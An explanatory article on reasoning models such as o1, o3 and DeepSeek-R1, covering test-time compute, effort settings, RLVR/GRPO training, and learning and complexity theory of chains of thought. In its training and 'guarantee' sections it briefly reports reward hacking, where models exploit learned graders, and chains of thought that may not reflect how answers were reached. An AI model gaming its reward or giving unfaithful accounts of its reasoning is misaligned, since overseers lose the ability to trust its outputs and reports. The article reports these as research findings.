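# Reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 and o3: what extended inference-time computation does and does not guarantee

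## What a reasoning model is, and what kinds of guarantee one could ask for

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Inference-time computation, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Reasoning models tend to use more of it on hard questions because they write longer chains of thought for them. OpenAI made the approach widely known with o1 in 2024 and o3 in 2025. As of late 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way.

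"Reasoning" is used here as a technical term, meaning that the model outputs an intermediate trace that goes through a task step by step. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against reading the term literally, just as nobody should expect an artificial neural network to work like a brain. The definition leaves open whether the trace leads to right answers and whether it shows how the model arrived at them. People who rely on these models want to know both, and may also want to know whether extra thinking time always helps, or whether some problems can't be solved without it. The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds.

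### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so it is the same for easy and hard questions. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word.

Each token of the text so far enters the bottom of the stack as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists, mixing information from earlier tokens into each one, and passes them to the next layer. At the top, the list for the last token yields a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again on the result. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker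 or the text reaches a length limit.

Suppose the question is what 17 times 24 makes. A model that answers at once has to get the first token of the answer out of a single forward pass. A model with a chain of thought can first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. By the time it comes to the answer, the partial results are there in the text, and the last pass only has to copy one of them. (Current models hardly need the help for numbers this small, but they would for numbers of thirty digits.)

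A model runs one forward pass for each token it generates, so if it has 100 layers, a 10-token answer takes 1,000 sequential layer steps and a 10,000-token answer takes a million. The steps are sequential because no pass can start until the previous one has produced its token. A longer prompt adds work but not sequential steps, because each layer processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore gets more sequential computation by generating more tokens, and only the token just chosen passes from the top layer back to the bottom.

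None of this makes the extra steps useful. A model can fill 10,000 tokens by repeating itself or elaborating on an early mistake.

### From a prompting technique to an effort setting

The idea of having a model write out its steps predates o1. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models did better on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense tasks when the prompt led them to produce intermediate steps, for instance by including a few worked examples. The method changed only the prompt and required no special training.

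OpenAI's contribution was to train models on a large scale to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely to recur. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of o1, to ChatGPT users and some developers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. Accuracy rose with the computation spent on training in one graph and with the computation spent on answering in the other. The second graph did much to spread the idea that a model will do better if it thinks for longer. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right meant multiplying the computation by the same factor.

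The full o1 followed on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, skipping "o2" because a mobile phone company owns the name. A smaller version, o3-mini, came out on 31 January 2025, and o3 on 16 April. OpenAI withheld the raw chain of thought from users for all of these models. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire o3 from ChatGPT that August, though developers could go on using it.

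o3-mini came with a choice of three effort levels, low, medium and high, and settings of this sort are now standard. The current models are all from November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on the 9th, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen generally available on the 12th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on the 17th. In its guide for developers, OpenAI lists seven effort values, running from "none" to "max", of which each model supports some; Astra rejects "none". Claude Fable 5.2 has five, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default. Google used to let developers set a thinking budget, a limit on reasoning expressed in tokens. According to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026), requests to Hydrogen that still contain one now fail, and developers choose a level instead.

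An effort level controls reasoning less strictly than a budget does. It shifts how readily and how extensively the model reasons, but the amount still varies with the question, from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes "low" as a level at which Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and "max" as one with no constraint on reasoning length. At "high" and above, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model reasons before almost every reply, even when the user has only said hello. In the company's tests at "medium" and above, telling the model in the prompt to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning first. The amount of reasoning at "high" can also differ from one Claude model to the next.

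Developers who want a firm limit can cap the total number of tokens. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the developer pays for the tokens but may get no answer, so OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

The differences between levels can be large. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which cost 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". At Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, these costs correspond to roughly 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 tokens, including both the reasoning and the drawing. Willison ran this one prompt once per level, and the ratios would differ for another prompt.

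### Three ways to spend the computation

A longer chain of thought is only one way to use extra computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen et al., 2026) uses a tree to classify the methods. The prompt is the root, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a finished response. A model that picks its tokens at random may reach a different leaf each time.

A model can use its whole token budget to extend a single attempt. The computation then goes into continuing that attempt, revising it or keeping it from ending too soon. Some methods prevent an early ending by suppressing the end marker or appending a phrase that prompts the model to continue. With this approach, 10,000 tokens give 10,000 forward passes in a row, the longest sequential computation possible within that budget. The weakness, as Hariri and colleagues point out, is that a model that starts with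 a misconception has no other attempt to fall back on and has to correct itself within the same one.

Another option is to sample several complete attempts and select among them. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 10,000, but they run independently, and none contains more than 1,000 successive passes through the model. This method produces a variety of candidates. A majority vote can then select the final answer, or a verifier (a program, proof checker or model) can accept, reject or score each candidate. Returning the highest-scoring candidate is called best-of-N. OpenAI reported o1's AIME results with one attempt per problem, with a vote among 64 attempts, and with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem, OpenAI gave a version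 of o1 extra training in programming and had it write many candidate programs for each problem. The system selected 50 of them based on their results on the contest's public test cases, their results on tests the model had written, and a learned score.

The third way is to search over partial attempts. The system scores unfinished texts, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. It might write twenty openings of 100 tokens each, keep the best four and extend each of those by 2,000 tokens. This again comes to 10,000 tokens in total, with at most 2,100 passes in a row. Such a search wastes less computation on unpromising openings than sampling complete attempts does, but it needs some way to judge a half-finished solution, and a wrong judgement can discard the one opening that would have led to the answer.

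Many systems combine these, usually by searching over partial attempts and then selecting among the finished ones, so a score "at 10,000 tokens" means little unless one knows how the system used them. Hariri and colleagues argue that studies are hard to compare when they report a single budget figure without the procedure, and they propose evaluating the whole system, including the verifier and the stopping rule.

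### Six things "guarantee" can mean

When someone claims that extended reasoning guarantees a result, the claim could be any of these:

1. Some weights exist that solve the problem. Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and the claim is that at least one setting of them gives the right answer to every input. An example would be a proof that some transformer can multiply any two whole numbers if it may write out the long multiplication. Theorists call this expressivity.

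2. Fewer steps cannot suffice. Whatever its weights, a transformer that writes too few tokens must get some inputs wrong. An example would be a proof that to follow a ball under shuffled cups, a model needs a number of tokens that grows with the number of swaps.

3. Training will find the solution. A given training method, with a feasible amount of data, arrives at weights that do the task. An example would be a proof that training on a million solved mazes produces, 99 times out of 100, a model that can solve new ones. The term for this is learnability.

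4. More computation raises accuracy. The same model gets more questions right when it may spend more on each. An example would be a promise that moving from "medium" to "high" effort never lowers the score on a tax law exam.

5. The text reports the real reasoning. The chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer, a property known as faithfulness. For example, if a stray note in the prompt gives away the solution and the model makes use of it, the chain of thought mentions the note.

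6. This answer is certified correct. The answer comes with a certificate, an object that lets anyone check it without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a model that declares 8,051 not to be prime can supply the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them.

The first claim does not imply the third, though the two are easy to confuse. Every scrambled Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most twenty moves, but the person holding it may not find such a solution. Similarly, a proof that suitable weights exist need not apply to any model that a company has trained. An impossibility proof of the second kind covers all possible weights, including those found by training, as long as the real model fits the mathematical description in the proof.

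The fourth claim is about averages. Hariri and colleagues write it as a curve,

G(B) = E[U(o_B(x))],

where x is a question, o_B(x) is what the system returns when it may spend a budget B, and U is the score for that output, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. E stands for the average over all the questions and over the random choices the system makes along the way. A guarantee would say that G never falls as B grows. The definition does not assume this, and the authors note that the word "scaling" should not suggest it. Even a curve that always rises would leave room for losses on single questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at low effort and 70 at high effort, it may have gained fifteen and lost five, and a user who has only one question to ask cannot tell beforehand which group it belongs to.

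Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A chain of thought can accurately record a bad argument, and a model can give a right answer after a chain of thought that played no part in producing it. OpenAI treated faithfulness as an open question when it announced o1, writing that the hidden chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model, assuming the chain was "faithful and legible".

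A certificate does not depend on any of the other five kinds of guarantee. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, whether the model found them through 10,000 tokens of reasoning or a lucky guess. This check applies only to that number and does not guarantee that the model will find the factors of the next one.

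## How training teaches a model to reason at length

A reasoning model begins with pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The resulting base model can write out the steps of a solution, but it often gets them wrong. Developers then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

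The best-known published method is the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher suggests that R1 might have influenced, in some way, almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes R1 and an earlier experiment, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual step of having the model imitate worked solutions. It prompted the base model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Training then repeated the same steps thousands of times.

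In each round the model writes 16 complete attempts at a question. It picks its tokens at random, so the attempts differ. A program then scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and using the markers properly earns a separate reward.

To turn these rewards into a training signal, DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which measures each attempt against the others at the same question. If the G attempts earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

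A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model is again asked for 17 times 24, but makes four attempts instead of 16. Its answers are 408, 398, 408 and 428. All four attempts use the markers properly, so they get the same format reward, which cancels out. The correctness rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

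The algorithm then changes the model's weights a little, which makes the two correct attempts more probable and the two wrong ones less so. In full, it maximises the average over all attempts of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL.

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The objective increases when ρ_i rises for an attempt with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip function removes any further gain once the ratio has moved more than ε from 1. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

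If only one of the four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and that of each wrong attempt −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers remove such questions from training. Whether a problem is useful depends on the model, because a problem that one model always fails may be one that another sometimes solves and a third always solves.

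R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. They came to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. After about 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

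### What the reward leaves open

Apart from the markers, only the final answer affects R1-Zero's reward, so the steps can be false, out of order or unreadable. A model that writes that 17 times 20 is 350, that 17 times 4 is 58, and that the two add up to 408 earns the full reward because its two mistakes cancel out. The algorithm also assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so the update makes a pointless detour in a correct attempt more probable too. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the hope that trial and reward will lead the model to sound intermediate steps. Sound steps reach right answers more often than unsound ones, so the reward tends to favor them, but it does not guarantee them.

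Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked some chains by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took the questions in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and read every chain that ended in the right answer. For a model trained with RLVR, 23 of the 25 such questions had at least one correct chain. For the other two, every right answer came from faulty reasoning.

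Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning steps unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

This freedom made R1-Zero's reasoning harder to read, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of example chains in a conversational style, and later added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. R1's accuracy on the AIME was down to 59.0% after training on the example chains, but the later stages raised it to 79.8%.

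R1 also had to learn things that no program can check, such as being helpful in conversation. DeepSeek trained a reward model for this on 66,000 pairs of better and worse responses, but used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Li and colleagues note that even checks by fixed rules can wrongly reject an answer that is equivalent to the expected one, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.

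### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published no comparable recipe for o1 or o3. When it announced o1, OpenAI called the training process "highly data-efficient" and said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, to break difficult steps into simpler ones and to try another approach when one wasn't working. The announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems and how OpenAI scored the attempts.

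Outsiders tried to infer the rest. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, written soon after the release, used o1's high price and the few chains of thought that OpenAI had shown to guess that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them before going on. Because an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a model and "not a system", the article supposed that a single network both wrote and rated the steps.

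The article also argued that it would be extremely hard for a language model to correct itself without some way of grading its steps. R1-Zero is evidence against that, because it learned to recheck its steps when only its final answer was rewarded. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 the same way.

Other developers have disclosed more about their training. Li and colleagues find that the published reports on models such as Kimi K1.5, Qwen3 and Magistral repeatedly describe the same methods: training on long example chains of reasoning, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and GRPO-style algorithms. They warn against crediting the algorithm with the gains, since the models also differ in their training problems, example chains and verifiers.

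### New abilities, or old ones made more likely

GRPO trains a model on its own attempts, so the results depend a good deal on the base model, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately. According to the company, the base model could therefore already propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training ever does more than that.

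Yue and colleagues compared open models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RLVR, giving them many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and with k in the hundreds it gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

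Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and that after training it solves A in 90% and B never. Its average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

The training method makes such a loss quite likely. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets 16 attempts per round, all 16 fail in 85% of rounds. The problem then provides no signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the central weakness of standard RLVR as the lack of successful attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need a new approach.

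Luck probably doesn't explain most of the right answers that base models reach when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the GSM8K chains and found that the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it solved. Base models also caught up in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. They already assigned a reasonable probability to the chains that the trained models produced. Only distillation, in which a model trains on chains written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

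Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the usual training runs were too short. They reported that a small model, after much longer training on varied tasks, solved some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

Longer training does not always have this effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes over the same set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

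They explain the fall with arithmetic. The model made eight attempts per question in each round. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 in a quadrillion. Pass@256 on that question is already almost 1, so further training can't raise it, but the training still concentrates probability on the chains the model already produces most often. Since most updates come from such questions, pass@256 would tend to fall even if the model were also learning to solve new problems. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learns to solve no new problems.

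Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although the model lost a larger number that it could previously solve. In another experiment, they trained only on questions where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no signal from eight failures, but Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, so training can make failed chains less likely.

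This is good evidence that the training can extend what a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that it creates wholly new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the concern about losses. Its modified training method did better than standard RLVR mostly because the model kept the ability to solve problems that its base version solved only occasionally. That evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

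*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The chance of completing a chain of steps without error shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore let a model find solutions that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how one defines the term.

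*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved models' behaviour by changing their output probabilities, while their internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. This supports the view that training mainly strengthens abilities the base model already has, at least for arithmetic. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that RLVR makes success more reliable on tasks the base model already solves often, and may produce new abilities on tasks at the edge of its competence.

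That seems the most reasonable reading for now, though the models in these comparisons are small. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest model that Yue and colleagues trained or tested on mathematics. Either way, a reasoning model may no longer be able to solve everything its base model could.

### How many examples it takes to learn a long chain

Learning theorists study the more general question of whether a long chain of thought is harder to learn than a short one. Joshi and colleagues proposed a mathematical model for studying this in 2025, and Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran answered the main open questions about that model in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026).

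The model's basic object is a next-token generator, a function f that takes any finite string of tokens and returns one more token. Applying f repeatedly, T times in all, and appending each new token to the string produces a chain of T tokens, the last of which counts as the answer. A transformer that always outputs its most probable next token is one such generator.

The learner knows that f belongs to a certain class of generators, but not which member it is. It receives prompts drawn at random. In one version of the problem, each prompt comes with the complete chain that f produces, and in the other it comes with only the final token. In both versions, the learner must predict the final token for new prompts from the same source. The theorems concern how many examples the learner needs to keep its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

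With complete chains, Hanneke and colleagues proved, the number of examples needed does not grow with T. At most

(c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples are enough, where c depends on the class of generators but not on the length of the chain. Joshi and colleagues had a bound that still grew with the logarithm of T. The proof uses the fact that a chain of T tokens contains T examples of the same function at work, one for each token. From a small selection of the training chains, the learner can build a group of generators whose majority vote reproduces all the others, and a rule that depends on so few examples must also do well on new prompts.

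With final answers only, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class. (The theorem covers every rate r that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂).)

Hanneke and colleagues give a simple class for which the number of examples needed grows fastest with T. The only tokens are 0 and 1, and each generator has its own infinite sequence of them. The generator returns the next bit if its input matches the beginning of that sequence, and 0 otherwise. Suppose T is 1,000 and a generator's sequence begins with 1,000 zeros. The prompts are strings of 1 to 1,000 zeros, and the answer to the prompt with i zeros is the bit at position i + 1,000. These thousand bits can have any values, so learning one answer doesn't help predict the other 999. But the complete chain for the longest prompt contains all of them. Fixing most of the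 bits in advance gives slower growth. If the unknown bits are spaced roughly like the square numbers, the number of examples grows with the square root of T.

Later work has sharpened the result for complete chains. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) credits the theorist Li with settling the optimal number of examples earlier in the year. Learning to produce a long chain is no harder, in terms of data, than learning to produce a single token. Li's method takes far too much computation to use, so Altabaa and colleagues found a simpler one, which trains several generators on random selections of the examples and lets them vote on every token. For chains of 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, 21 generators are enough. A single generator that fits all the training chains may still need a number of examples that grows with the logarithm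 of T, which matters in practice because developers normally train only one model.

How much a complete chain helps also depends on its content. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often a wrong rule would visibly differ from the correct one. Suppose a rule gives wrong answers to only 1% of questions, but its steps differ from the correct ones on half of all questions. A learner would need about 100 examples, on average, to detect the error from answers alone, but only about two if it also saw the steps. A chain that is the same under every rule, such as a stock phrase about thinking carefully, would add no information.

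### Where the theorems stop applying

Hanneke and colleagues' results rest on several assumptions. One is that the class of generators has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule says yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. One class with infinite VC dimension can be learned without any examples when T is even, but cannot be learned when T is odd, even from complete chains.

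The theory also assumes that each prompt has a single correct answer, produced by a generator that belongs to the class. Assuming a single answer suits yes-or-no questions, but a mathematical statement may have many valid proofs, as the paper notes.

Reinforcement learning on a real model does not match either version of the problem. There are no target chains to copy, since the model writes its own and any chain with the right ending earns the reward. It also differs from the version that trains on final answers, because in the theorem every answer gives the learner information, whereas R1-Zero learned nothing from a question on which all 16 of its attempts failed, so what it could learn in a round depended on what it could already do. R1-Zero also began with what it had learned in pretraining, which the theory leaves out.

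Distillation and the initial training of R1 on example chains are closer to learning from complete chains. Even in these cases, the bounds only concern how many examples the learner needs. They assume that it can find a generator that fits the data, which is much of the difficulty for a large neural network.

### Learning to go beyond the length of the training examples

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, finds weights that solve certain problems by chain of thought. Their transformer has only one layer and learns from correct chains rather than from rewards. In the artificial tasks they studied, the model is given a starting state and a list of moves, and has to write down the state after each move.

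How well the trained transformer handles longer lists of moves depends on how many different moves lead from one position to another. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation takes the pointer from 2 to 5. For tasks like this, a transformer trained on short problems can also solve much longer ones, up to length d^c, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When a ball is hidden under one of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles take it from cup 1 to cup 3. For tasks like this, the transformer can only solve problems up to a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

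The difference comes from how the model finds the current state and the next move at each step, which it does by giving some parts of the text more weight than others. Training concentrates nearly all the weight on the right places for the dial, but for the cups, other moves in the list still receive some of it, and a longer list has more of these moves.

The cup-shuffling task is also harder in another way. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it for long lists without writing out steps. Huang and colleagues proved that the model can still train itself to solve longer problems. It writes chains for problems of a length it can already handle, trains on those chains, and can then solve problems twice as long. Ten rounds multiply the length by about a thousand. In their experiments, after several rounds the transformer was as accurate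 on the shuffling task as it had been on the dial.

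## What a chain of thought lets a transformer compute

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Researchers have used it to work out what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass and how much more it can compute with a chain of thought of a given length. Whether a transformer has to write out steps to follow a ball under shuffled cups, for example, depends on a conjecture in this field. The theorems describe what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, not whether training will find those weights.

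### What fits into one forward pass

In this theory, a circuit is a network of simple gates that take bits as input and output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for every length n.

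A problem is in the class TC0 if it can be solved by a family of circuits, built from these gates, whose depth is the same for every n and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input.

A forward pass also consists of a fixed number of parallel rounds. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how to turn a forward pass into a circuit. Each operation within a layer becomes a small circuit. The most demanding is attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens and has to average up to n numbers to do so. With majority gates, a circuit can compute this average at constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, joining the circuits for all the layers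 still gives a constant depth.

The argument assumes that the numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits, just enough to count positions. For a text of a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer is limited to a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

TC0 includes sorting a list and multiplying two numbers of any length, so its limits don't explain why trained models need a chain of thought for long multiplications. The problems that theorists believe lie outside TC0 are ones where each step depends on the one before.

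One example is running a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. Tracking the ball under five cups takes such a machine, with one state for each cup and each swap as an input symbol. With four cups or fewer, the task stays inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that running finite-state machines is in general as hard as any problem in NC1, the class for circuits of two-input gates whose depth may grow with log n. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through lists of swaps of every length in one pass.

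Similar conjectures imply that other problems are also out of reach. One is directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. Another is deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution with no negative values. The second problem is as hard as any in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

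These limits describe what happens as input length grows without bound. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, construct transformers that run any finite-state machine in one pass, provided the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, so a list of a million moves takes about 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers may therefore be able to process quite long lists without a chain of thought. The construction does not show whether training would find the necessary weights.

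### Parity, one bit at a time

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For the string 10110101, a model could write the running parities, meaning the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

The last token is the answer, and it is correct because the string has five 1s, an odd number. Each token depends on only two bits, the parity just written and the next bit of the string. The new parity is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Without the chain, the model has to compute the parity of all eight bits in one pass.

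Parity is in TC0, because majority gates can count the 1s, so it doesn't strictly need this method. But the method works unchanged for every finite-state machine, including those believed to lie outside TC0. For the shuffled cups, each token would give the ball's position after one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine by writing out its successive states, using n + 1 tokens for an input of n symbols. To write the fifth state, for example, the transformer needs the fourth state, which is the token it has just written, and the fifth symbol, which attention retrieves from the input. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token's numbers separately, acts as the machine's transition table and supplies the fifth state.

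### How much each length of chain adds

The general result compares transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite list of states and one or more tapes. Each tape is divided into cells that hold one symbol each, and has a head over one of its cells. At every step the machine reads the symbols under its heads. A fixed table then determines which symbols it writes there, whether each head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. A Turing machine can run any computer program, though more slowly than an ordinary computer.

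TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine solves in at most about t(n) steps on inputs of length n, leaving aside constant factors. SPACE(s(n)) is the same for the number of tape cells it uses, in other words its memory. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer solves after writing t(n) tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds are

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

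and, up to logarithmic factors,

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. The first inclusion means that t tokens are enough to reproduce t steps of a Turing machine.

The other two inclusions are upper bounds on what a chain can compute, and their proofs have a Turing machine simulate the transformer rather than the reverse. The machine carries out at most n + t forward passes, each over at most n + t tokens, which gives the squared terms. For memory, it only has to store the t tokens written so far. A single pass needs just log n cells of working space, because every problem in TC0 can be solved in that much memory, and the machine can reuse this space for each token.

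Suppose the input and the chain of thought are each 1,000 tokens long. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in 1,000 steps, but nothing that requires more than two million steps. The upper limit holds for any choice of weights.

How much a chain helps depends on how its length grows with the input length n. A chain that grows only with log n adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with such chains stay within what can be computed in logarithmic memory, and a sharper result in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey places them in TC0. This holds because so few chains are possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 10, there are only 1,024. A circuit can contain a separate part for each possible chain, check in parallel whether every token is the one the transformer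 would have written next, and take the answer from the only chain that passes.

The number of chains is polynomial in n for any fixed vocabulary, but the polynomial can be enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^50 possible chains of length 10. The theory allows a circuit of that size, but nobody could build one, so the theorem does not show that ten tokens are useless to a real model.

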